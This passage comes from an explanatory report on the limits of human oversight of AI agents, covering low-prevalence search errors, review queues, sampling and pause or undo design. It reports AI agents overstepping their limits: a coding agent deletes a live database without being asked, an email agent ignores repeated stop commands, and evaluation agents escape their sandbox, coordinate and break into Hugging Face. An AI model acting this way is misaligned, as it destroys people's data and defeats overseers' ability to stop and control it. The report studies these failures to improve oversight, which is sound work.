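*criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. In the experiment with hazard rates of 50% and 4%, false alarms fell from 8.6% at the higher rate to 1.4% at the lower one. Sensitivity didn't change significantly, but the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99. When hazards were rare, people could distinguish them about as well as before, but they needed stronger evidence to call something a hazard.

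Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. They also found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers.

Extra time may give a reviewer more evidence, but it doesn't make someone who has approved 200 harmless commands any more willing to believe that the next one is dangerous.

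#### Whether slowing down helps

Attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect by slowing people down have had mixed results. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, showed people half of the items in a search before the other half so that they couldn't rush, but this didn't reduce their errors.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was to insert short periods in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also produced more false alarms.

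Some misses, however, happen because people respond too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets often knew a target was there but had already pressed the wrong button. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. Being able to correct answers helped less with road hazards, where participants still missed 34% of rare hazards, compared with 18% of common ones.

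Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of the effect between experiments with short time limits and those with none. They caution that experiments with strict deadlines often use easier searches, which could hide a benefit of having more time.

A second look may help if the reviewer missed the error by chance. *Errors in visual search* concludes that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and that little besides more time and attention is likely to help. If each look independently missed 30% of errors, two looks together would miss 9%. But a reviewer's second look may not be independent if they decided the first time that the document was fine.

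More time also doesn't guarantee more attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 searches. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether participants had been thinking about the task. When their minds had wandered, participants were less accurate and took longer to decide that no target was present. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

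A company that records how long its reviewers spend on each document could therefore mistake a long, inattentive review for a careful one.

#### What this means for people reviewing AI

These experiments probably overstate the low-prevalence effect for many AI reviewers. The effect is stronger when people learn after every answer whether they were right, because the feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. Without this feedback, participants in the road experiments missed 27% of rare hazards and 24% of common ones, which wasn't a significant difference, although Song and Wolfe's reanalysis did find a smaller effect. A reviewer who approves an AI-written report may not learn for months, if ever, whether it contained an error.

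Searching a picture also differs from reading a contract, and most reviewers get longer than a third of a second. But the experiments show that people can miss something they are able to see, which is the risk when a dangerous command appears after dozens of safe ones.

Besides the low-prevalence effect, reviewers face the vigilance decrement, which sets in during long monitoring, and approval fatigue, which can lead people to turn off permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

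All three causes could have contributed to the decline in Anthropic's experiment. After 50 prompts, testers had been working for some time, had answered many similar questions, and had good reason to think that dangerous commands were rare. We can't separate the effects of these causes using the results, although the causes call for different remedies. A break might restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it wouldn't change their belief that the next command is probably safe.

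### When extra time helps

Extra time helps most when reviewers use it to examine something they can check, and when they expect that it might be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues' experiment with 479 people gives some direct evidence about expectations. The researchers gave two groups 25 seconds for predictions in which the AI system had low confidence, but told only one group about the low confidence. When these predictions were wrong, the group that knew got 43.8% of the cases right, and the other group got 37.5% right. No group got the warning without the extra time, so the warning might also have helped people who had less time.

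Suppose an employee has ten minutes to check an AI-written refund letter. They have the customer's order on the screen and know that the system sometimes gets dates wrong, so they can spend most of that time comparing the letter with the order. Two minutes would probably be too few. If the same employee had to approve a shell command they didn't understand, they could look at it for an hour and be no better able to tell whether it was safe.

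## How quickly an AI agent's actions become irreversible

An AI agent can do lasting damage in seconds if it has access to something valuable and nothing makes it wait. In the best-documented incidents, the time between the first warning and the worst of the damage ranged from a few seconds to several weeks. It depended more on what the agent could access than on how fast the agent worked.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

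On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a test copy of PocketOS's system when it ran into a problem with its login details. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups.

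The deletion took nine seconds. Crane doesn't say how long the agent worked on the login problem first, so a developer reading its log might have had some warning. But the command ran without a confirmation prompt and couldn't be undone.

Crane told Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

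Railway later recovered all of the data, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway's staff seem to have been unsure what was recoverable. When another customer lost a volume on April 13, an employee replied that this kind of deletion was immediate and permanent (Railway, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026).

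Although the deletion turned out to be reversible, the disruption it caused that Saturday could not be undone. When a business depends on its data every day, the harm grows until someone restores the data.

### Three minutes of telling an agent to stop

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, noticed her agent's mistake as it happened but couldn't stop it in time. In February 2026, she was using OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini, to sort her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved.

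A Meta director had told her OpenClaw agent to wait, and this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction in the process.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post and a screenshot of her messages. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed every process on it. The agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

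Yue had already noticed the problem and decided what to do, so most of the delay came from getting the agent to stop. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". If the agent deleted 200 emails at a steady rate over four minutes, a stop command that worked at 6:01 would have saved about 150 of them.

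The emails may have been recoverable. The agent's notes mention moving them to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. Yue didn't say in her post whether she got them back.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automated systems were acting faster than people could respond long before AI agents existed. On August 1, 2012, a trading system at the US broker Knight Capital malfunctioned while filling 212 customer orders. It made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost over $460 million (US Securities and Exchange Commission order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

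Senior staff saw large, unexpected positions building up when the market opened at 9:30 a.m. They tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed new software from seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the fault on those servers too.

Knight's staff could have stopped the system without knowing what was wrong with it. If the losses grew steadily, disconnecting it after five minutes would have avoided about $400 million of them. But Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

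Knight had much longer to find the fault before the market opened. In 2005, it moved the function that told an old piece of code when to stop sending orders, and it did not retest the code. In late July 2012, a technician updating the system missed one of its eight servers, which left the old code in place there. Nobody checked the technician's work. From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error.

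That gave Knight 89 minutes to prevent the losses entirely. The emails stand out now because we know which ones mattered, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of that kind. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, warns against reading the SEC's order as a post-mortem. The SEC was establishing whether Knight had broken a rule, not explaining how the morning looked to the people working there.

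### Nine weeks before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organization METR, with help from Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test would score them (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

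The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in a training run tries to get around its lack of internet access and fails |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of the forbidden access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an evaluation run, but the on-call team advises that they needn't stop it |
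| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 | Agents run their first commands inside Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover its agents' role and begin containing them |

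Over a weekend, the agents inside Hugging Face went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers) in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the attack, but nobody raised the priority of the alerts, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

The agents had been inside for about two and a half days when Hugging Face cut them off. Much of the activity had already died down by then. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12, but couldn't determine why.

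Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with its public models or datasets (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). But the agents had copied private material, including solutions to hacking tests and four private code repositories, and the copying can't be undone.

OpenAI had far longer to act than Hugging Face did. Agents entered Hugging Face more than six weeks after an OpenAI team first noticed forbidden internet access, and two weeks after the June 27 alert. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

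Stopping the June run wouldn't necessarily have prevented the break-in, because the attack came from new runs in July. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found, but agents found another way out about a day after the evaluations resumed. The people leading the response didn't yet know that agents had been sharing information on an improvised message board, so they fixed only part of the problem.

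OpenAI discovered its role a week after the attack ended. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because someone had used them to attack it.

### Were people too slow?

It's hard to say how fast a person could reasonably have responded to each incident. In Microsoft's experiment with a web-browsing agent, people who caught an error took about four minutes, and they were already looking for one. Someone who is asleep or at lunch needs longer. The third column of the table gives rough estimates on that basis, assuming that someone sees the warning and can act on it.

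| Case | Time from warning to serious harm | Plausible human response time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | 9 seconds, plus any warning in the agent's log | A few minutes | Contacted Railway within 10 minutes |
| Yue's inbox | Minutes at most | Under a minute with a working stop button | Tried to stop the agent for over 3 minutes |
| Knight, before the market opened | 89 minutes | Under an hour | Didn't act on the emails |
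| Knight, after the market opened | Seconds, with losses growing for 45 minutes | A few minutes | Stopped the orders after 45 minutes |
| Inside Hugging Face | Under 13 hours | A few hours | Cut off access after about 2.5 days |
| OpenAI, from the June 27 alert | 14 days | A day or two | Contained the agents after 23 days |

At PocketOS, almost nobody could have reacted in time. Yue and the staff at Knight couldn't have prevented all the harm once it started, but a quick way to stop the system would have prevented most of it. In the other three rows, people had enough time but didn't use it. Like the driver in San Antonio, they had warnings that didn't indicate what was about to happen.

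### How pipelines remove pauses

A pipeline can release a faulty change to a program while a reviewer is still reading it. If automated tests take 8 minutes and the release takes another 12, the reviewer has 20 minutes, plus however long the pipeline waits for approval. More generally:

*review window = running time of the remaining steps + any waits before the first irreversible step*

Faster computers shorten the running time. Automation often removes the waits, which usually make up most of the window.

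PocketOS would have had a wait of 48 hours if a person had deleted the volume from Railway's dashboard. The agent instead used the API, the interface through which other software sends Railway commands, and the API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated pipelines and deployment scripts had always relied on the API to do what they asked. This makes sense for a script that someone has written and tested in advance. But an agent may come up with a deletion partway through a task, when nobody has checked whether it's a good idea. (Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.)

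Broad credentials can also remove pauses. If an agent's credentials work only on a test system, it has to ask someone before it can touch the live one. The PocketOS agent didn't have to ask, because it found a token, a sort of password for software, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data and backups. With that token, one command could reach everything the company needed to keep running. Crane blames Railway for giving every token full access. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer narrower tokens, but admits that the setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create.

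Something similar happened at Hugging Face. According to noze, a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several clusters. Someone had given the account too much access years earlier.

Agents can also pass work to one another without waiting for a person. Zhu and Cai note that a model's output once just gave a person something to read, but may now edit a program or schedule another agent. In the Hugging Face attack, more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. METR examined the records of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

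Once one of these agents had posted stolen credentials to the board, stopping that agent didn't stop the others from using them. OpenAI hadn't intended these agents to communicate, so they aren't typical of agents that companies deliberately connect, but any connected agents can create the same difficulty for a person trying to intervene.

### Actions that leave time and actions that don't

Unsent drafts and unmerged code usually leave the most time to catch a mistake. A recoverable deletion can be undone for a fixed period, such as 48 hours on Railway. Payments, published secrets and permanent deletions leave almost no time.

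People can sometimes limit the damage from these actions without reversing them. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stock by mistake. It could get out of these positions only by trading again at a loss. A company that accidentally publishes a password can change it, but can't take back whatever somebody copied in the meantime.

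A command may not show whether its effects can be reversed. Deleting a volume looks the same to a reviewer whether or not a backup exists. Size doesn't help the reviewer tell either. As Zhu and Cai point out, a short API request may affect a live bank or hospital, while a vast simulated world may be easy to reset.

Even a draft code change can have effects if it starts an automated process. On July 13, agents opened a draft change to Hugging Face's code. Nobody merged or released it, but opening it started an automated process that ran some of the agents' code.

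Whether an action can still be reversed also depends on when somebody notices it. Suppose an agent that tidies a company's files deletes one contract a week because it mistakes it for a duplicate. The company can restore files for 30 days after they are deleted. If someone notices after a week, the company can restore everything. If nobody notices for three months, it can restore only the last four or five contracts, and the other eight or so are gone, even though each deletion was reversible when the agent made it.

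### Slow harms that nobody notices

Most of the famous agent failures are fast, but they may not be typical. A fast failure has an obvious victim and an exact time, and it makes a good story. Crane published his account the day after the deletion and invited reporters to get in touch. The deletion of Yue's emails has its own entry in the OECD's incident monitor, which draws on news coverage (OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026)).

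Slow failures are easier to miss. If an agent undercharges by $4 on each of 200 invoices a day, the company loses $24,000 over 30 working days without anything seeming to go wrong on any single day. Someone who finds the error may fix it quietly, without working out when it began.

If fast and slow failures were equally common, but people reported half of the fast ones and a twentieth of the slow ones, about 91% of the reported failures would be fast. The cases in the table are probably skewed toward fast failures too, since only cases with precise times were included. The table also leaves out every case in which a reviewer caught the problem in time, because people rarely write incident reports about those.

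An incident can also seem faster than it was if the account of it starts late. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on July 9, two days before the agents got in (Hugging Face, 2026), while OpenAI's starts on May 8. Knight's failure lasted 45 minutes from the first bad trade, but the untested change to its code was made seven years earlier.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a slow failure in an experiment at Anthropic, where Claude ran an office vending machine. After a month, the business had lost money. Claude had repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and given employees steep discounts when they asked. The sums were trivial, and no single sale was an emergency. A person could have corrected the prices on any day, but only by looking at the accounts as a whole, since one cheap cube could have been a promotion.

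For failures like this, it matters how often someone checks as well as how carefully. Suppose an error begins at a random moment, someone checks every *T* days, and each check has a probability *p* of catching it. On average, the error lasts for:

*delay = T × (1/p − ½)*

A careful weekly check with a 50% chance of catching the error finds it after 10.5 days on average, while a quick daily check with a 20% chance finds it after 4.5 days. This assumes that each check is an independent chance to spot the error, which is optimistic, because a reviewer who mistook the cheap cubes for a promotion on Monday will probably do the same on Tuesday.

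## How the volume of output shortens the time for each item

A reviewer who works eight hours a day can spend 8 minutes on each of 60 items, 48 seconds on each of 600, or 4.8 seconds on each of 6,000. In the Philadelphia crash, the stopped Hyundai was in view for about 5 seconds. So the volume of output alone can give a reviewer as little time for each item as a driver has to react, even if nothing bad happens while the reviewer thinks.

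Reviewers can divide their time unevenly, which gives them an advantage over drivers. Someone who spends 4 seconds on each of 5,900 items has 52 seconds for each of the other 100. A driver can't save up time on a quiet stretch of road and use it in an emergency. But the reviewer has to tell within 4 seconds whether each item deserves a longer look, and keep doing so all day.

### When reviews queue up

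Dividing the day among the items also ignores when they arrive. Suppose a review takes ten minutes on average, so a reviewer can complete six an hour, and five items arrive each hour. A queue still forms, because some items arrive close together and some take much longer than ten minutes to review.

In the simplest model of random arrivals, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review, in hours, is:

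*average time = 1 ÷ (reviews the person can complete per hour − arrivals per hour)*

| Arrivals per hour | Average time from arrival to completion |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 1 hour |
| 5.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 5.9 | 10 hours |
| 6 or more | Grows without limit |

Going from 5 items an hour to 5.7 adds only 14% more work but more than triples the average time. At exactly six an hour, the reviewer could keep up only by never being idle, because they can't make up time lost in quiet spells. At seven an hour, the backlog grows by about 40 items in a 40-hour week.

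The model assumes one reviewer, who takes items in the order they arrive and never speeds up or takes a break. It also assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most reviews take less than ten minutes while a few take far longer. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the average would fall to 35 minutes at five items an hour and to 1 hour 45 minutes at 5.7. The averages describe the long run, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue will usually do better.

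Agents can make the queue worse by delivering work in bursts. Vorwerck describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes waiting in the morning. If ten engineers did this and one colleague began reviewing the 30 changes at 9 a.m., averaging ten minutes on each without a break, the last review would finish at 2 p.m.

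If the work is already in use while it waits for review, a mistake that takes ten minutes to find may affect customers for more than three hours before the reviewer finds it.

When the queue gets too long, people can wait, skim, sample, add reviewers or produce less. The table uses the same model to compare these choices for a reviewer who receives 5.7 items an hour.

| Choice | Average time from arrival to completion | Drawback |
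|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 hours 20 minutes | Everything is late |
| Skim, taking 8 minutes instead of 10 | 33 minutes | Less careful reviews |
| Sample half of the items at random | 19 minutes | Nobody reads the other half |
| Add a second reviewer to the same queue | 13 minutes | Another salary |
| Produce 5 items an hour | 1 hour | 12% less output |

Skimming is probably the most tempting choice because it removes five-sixths of the delay, requires nobody's permission, and does no visible harm until a reviewer misses a problem. Hiring another reviewer works better but requires a budget.

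### How much code people now have to review

Some of the best evidence on volume comes from AI companies, whose engineers use agents heavily. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company reports that human code review "has become a new bottleneck".

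Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, so eight times as much code isn't eight times as much useful work. But someone still has to review the extra lines, whether or not they are useful.

Engineers who no longer write code have more time to review it. Suppose an engineer used to spend six hours a day writing code and two hours reviewing it. If they now spend all eight hours reviewing, their review time quadruples. If there is also eight times as much code, each line gets half as much review time as before. That is much better than the eighth it would get if the engineer still reviewed for two hours a day, but it assumes that the engineer does nothing else.

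Managing agents takes up some of that time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call this "meta-work". It includes monitoring agents' pipelines and building tools to see what the agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in six months. Because this is a share of sessions, not working hours, it doesn't show how much of the week employees spend managing agents.

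By August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, describes the report's estimate of how long one person would take to read everything their agents write in a week:

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
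| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of this output. Dan Davies asked how many words a manager can check carefully in a day, and the answer must be well below what these engineers' agents produce.

These figures don't mean that engineers should read all of an agent's output, which can include notes and failed attempts that nobody needs once the work is finished. But the estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which may suit a memo but is surely too fast for checking unfamiliar code.

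Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic waiting for someone's input. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, objects that this figure counts a person going home for the night as a bottleneck. That could explain much of the 80%. An agent that worked nonstop during its owner's 40-hour week and waited for the other 128 hours would be waiting 76% of the time.

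It is less clear whether reviewers are letting more mistakes through. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report by Wilmers and colleagues, gives some reassuring results. Commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, but engineers deleted or reverted code written by agents at about the same rate as code written by people. If review had become useless, they might have deleted or reverted agents' code more often. However, people revert only the mistakes they notice, and a company producing code this fast may not have noticed them all yet.

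#### How often agents still need people

AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to October 2026 company figures reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the company's new model, also reports that "humans remain involved" as parts of AI research become automated.

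At OpenAI, agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, so people at both companies still have plenty to do. But neither figure measures how long they spend on each piece of work. An engineer counts as steering a code change whether they type one sentence or work on it all afternoon.

#### Review outside the AI companies

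Most companies have probably seen an increase much smaller than eightfold. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study by Sarkar that found that organizations using Cursor's agent merged 26% more changes than those that didn't.

Even a 26% increase can cause long delays for a busy reviewer. In the queue model, a reviewer who receives 4.5 changes an hour finishes each one an average of 40 minutes after it arrives. With 26% more changes, the average rises to about three hours.

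Data from software teams suggest that something like this is happening. In *The AI Productivity Paradox*, Faros AI (2025) analyzed records from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but their review times were 91% longer. Their changes were also much larger on average, so the extra time may reflect both longer waits and more code to read. Faros AI sells software for measuring developers' productivity, and teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways.

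Anthropic reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Many of these commits belong to personal projects that nobody reviews, so reviewers' work hasn't necessarily grown fourteenfold. But the number of people who can review code hasn't grown that fast either.

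None of these figures measures how carefully people read. A company can easily count the changes its engineers approved, but it would have to plant known errors or study reviewers closely to find out how many they examined. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI labs publish data on how well people oversee the actions of the labs' agents. Such data would be more useful than another count of commits.

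### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Reviewers were spending only seconds on important decisions before AI agents became common. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

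Insurance rules in many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons. At Cigna, a computer system called PxDx checked whether the company considered each test or procedure acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the system sent the claim to a doctor to sign the denial. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without looking at patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

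Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the process does not let doctors reject claims without examining them, and that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right codes. It also said that these reviews happen after treatment and so don't deny anyone care.

Cigna's last point means that the doctors had no physical deadline. A patient who had already had a blood test wouldn't have been harmed if a doctor had spent ten minutes on the claim. The limit was how much doctors' time Cigna was willing to pay for. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months.

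A second or two might have been long enough for the doctors to confirm that two codes didn't match, which the computer had already done, but it was too short to consider whether an unusual patient needed an unusual test.

Patients could appeal, but the company estimated that only 5% would, according to a document ProPublica found. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without anyone looking at them again.

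The PxDx case shows that a legal requirement for human review can coexist with almost no reviewing if nobody also sets a minimum time or a maximum number of cases. But PxDx was a fairly simple system, and the case concerns what one company asked of its doctors, so other reviewers with large workloads may not behave the same way.

### Oversight saturation

Oversight becomes saturated when reviewers have no more attention to give, so more output doesn't increase the total scrutiny. Reviewers can reach this point while still approving or rejecting every item.

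Suppose halving the time for each item also halves the share of errors a reviewer catches. If an agent then doubles its output, the reviewer catches the same number of errors as before, and all the additional errors get through. If the share caught falls by more than half, the reviewer catches fewer errors than before despite reviewing more items.

The table gives a hypothetical example. One item in a hundred contains an error, and the reviewer works for ten eight-hour days.

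| Items per day | Time for each | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 minutes | 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 600 | 48 seconds | 40% | 24 | 36 |
| 6,000 | 4.8 seconds | 2% | 12 | 588 |

When the volume rises from 60 items a day to 600, the number of errors the reviewer misses rises from 1 to 36. The reviewer also catches almost five times as many errors, so a manager who saw only the number caught might think the reviewer was doing better.

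At the rates Rastogi and colleagues measured, a reviewer who cut the time for each item from 25 seconds to 10 would catch 48% of errors instead of 67%, but would review two and a half times as many items. For every 100 errors in the old workload, the new one would contain 250. The reviewer would catch 120 instead of 67, but miss 130 instead of 33. So a reviewer can miss about four times as many errors well before oversight is completely saturated.

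Deciding what to look at also takes the reviewer's attention. Hochstein quotes an engineer at Anthropic who compared agents to children. One child wants a juice box opened and another is bleeding from a cut finger, but both ask with "the same level of concern". If 50 requests look equally urgent, the reviewer has to read at least part of each to find the one that matters.

Saturation is hard to see from outside. If reviewers keep working carefully, the queue grows and somebody complains, but if they speed up, the queue stays short and the records show that a person approved everything. Neely points out that a safeguard that depends on people's attention can get worse without this appearing in a compliance report. In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, testers answered every prompt but refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

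A company can relieve saturation by slowing its own agents, but it may not control all the agents that create work for its staff. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from those in which several organizations' agents interact. In the second kind, no single organization can control the whole system. For example, if a supplier's agent starts sending a retailer 3,000 revised invoices a day instead of 30, the retailer's accountants can't pause the agent. They can refuse the invoices, pay them after a brief look, or ask the supplier to stop.

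### How much sampling can do

One reply to this problem is that reviewers don't need to read all of an agent's output. They could check a sample, as factories have long done with their products.

Suppose an agent produces 6,000 items a day and a reviewer reads 60 of them, chosen at random, for 8 minutes each. If 5% of the items are wrong, the sample will contain three errors on average, with about a 5% chance of containing none. If the reviewer notices one, they can stop the agent and look for the others.

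Rare errors are much harder to find this way. If each item has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* items contains no errors is approximately:

*chance of missing every error = (1 − p)ⁿ*

If one item in a thousand is wrong, the agent makes about six errors a day. A sample of 60 has about a 94% chance (0.999⁶⁰) of including none of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the six, the reviewer would have to read about 2,360 items, which would take 39 working days at 8 minutes each. Even then, the reviewer might miss the error while reading the item.

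A sample with no errors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If a reviewer reads 60 items and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%, which would mean 300 errors a day.

Sampling works better when the same error keeps happening. If each day's sample has a 6% chance of including the error, the reviewer will come across it after about 17 days on average, by which time the agent will have made it about 100 times. That may be acceptable if the errors are misspelled street names that someone can correct, but not if each one sends a patient's records to the wrong person. A 1% sample also has a 99% chance of missing a harmful error that happens only once, such as a command that deletes a database.

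Reviewers can catch more errors, or more harmful ones, by choosing items that are more likely to be wrong or would do more damage if they were. If half of the six daily errors are in 60 large refunds, a reviewer who reads those 60 will see three errors a day instead of one every few weeks. But reviewers need to know where errors tend to occur. If the agent starts making mistakes in small refunds, a reviewer who reads only the large ones will never see them, so it makes sense to keep choosing some items at random.

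#### Reviewing many items together

Reviewing items as a group can help when they have a common cause. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors in Anthropic's systems. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Reviewing 800 fixes separately, at ten minutes each, would take 133 hours. If they all apply the same rule, a reviewer could spend a day checking the rule and a few examples, and would probably understand the work better than someone who had skimmed every fix.

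But when people approve changes as a group, one wrong decision affects the whole group. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of errors, and 100 changes contain the same mistake. If the reviewer judges each change separately and independently, about 30 of the mistakes get through. If the reviewer judges them together, there is a 70% chance that none gets through and a 30% chance that all 100 do. The average is 30 either way, but judging the changes together makes a very large failure much more likely.

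Grouping also hides exceptions. Cigna's doctors could sign 50 denials together because the claims had all failed the same kind of check, even though the patients differed. A reviewer who approves 100 similar changes may not notice that the 73rd applies to the live database instead of the test one.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also saved time by doing some of the oversight before there was anything to review. They restricted what the agent could do and worked out a plan with it, as well as monitoring it and reading its code afterwards. A developer who spends 20 minutes on a plan may prevent a mistake that would otherwise appear in 50 files. Somebody still has to look at the files to check that the agent followed the plan. Most of the developers were experienced, and they aimed for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect. Less experienced developers might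 find it harder to judge which files they can safely leave unread.

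## Whether automatic checks, pauses and undo can give people time

Designers can give people more time to catch a machine's mistakes by making the machine stop when nobody responds, checking routine actions automatically, delaying an action's effects, or keeping a way to undo it. These methods can prevent a lot of harm, but some harm can't be undone, and a longer delay usually helps only if somebody reviews the action before the delay ends.

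### Stopping when the driver doesn't respond

Under the United Nations lane-keeping regulation, a Level 3 car has to cope with a driver who ignores a takeover request. The process has several steps:

1. The car asks the driver to take over as soon as it detects a problem. If it knows about the problem in advance, such as a highway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before getting there.
2. It keeps driving while it waits, and turns off any entertainment on its built-in screens.
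3. Within four seconds, it makes the alert stronger.
4. If the driver still hasn't responded, it starts to stop, no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 meters per second squared.
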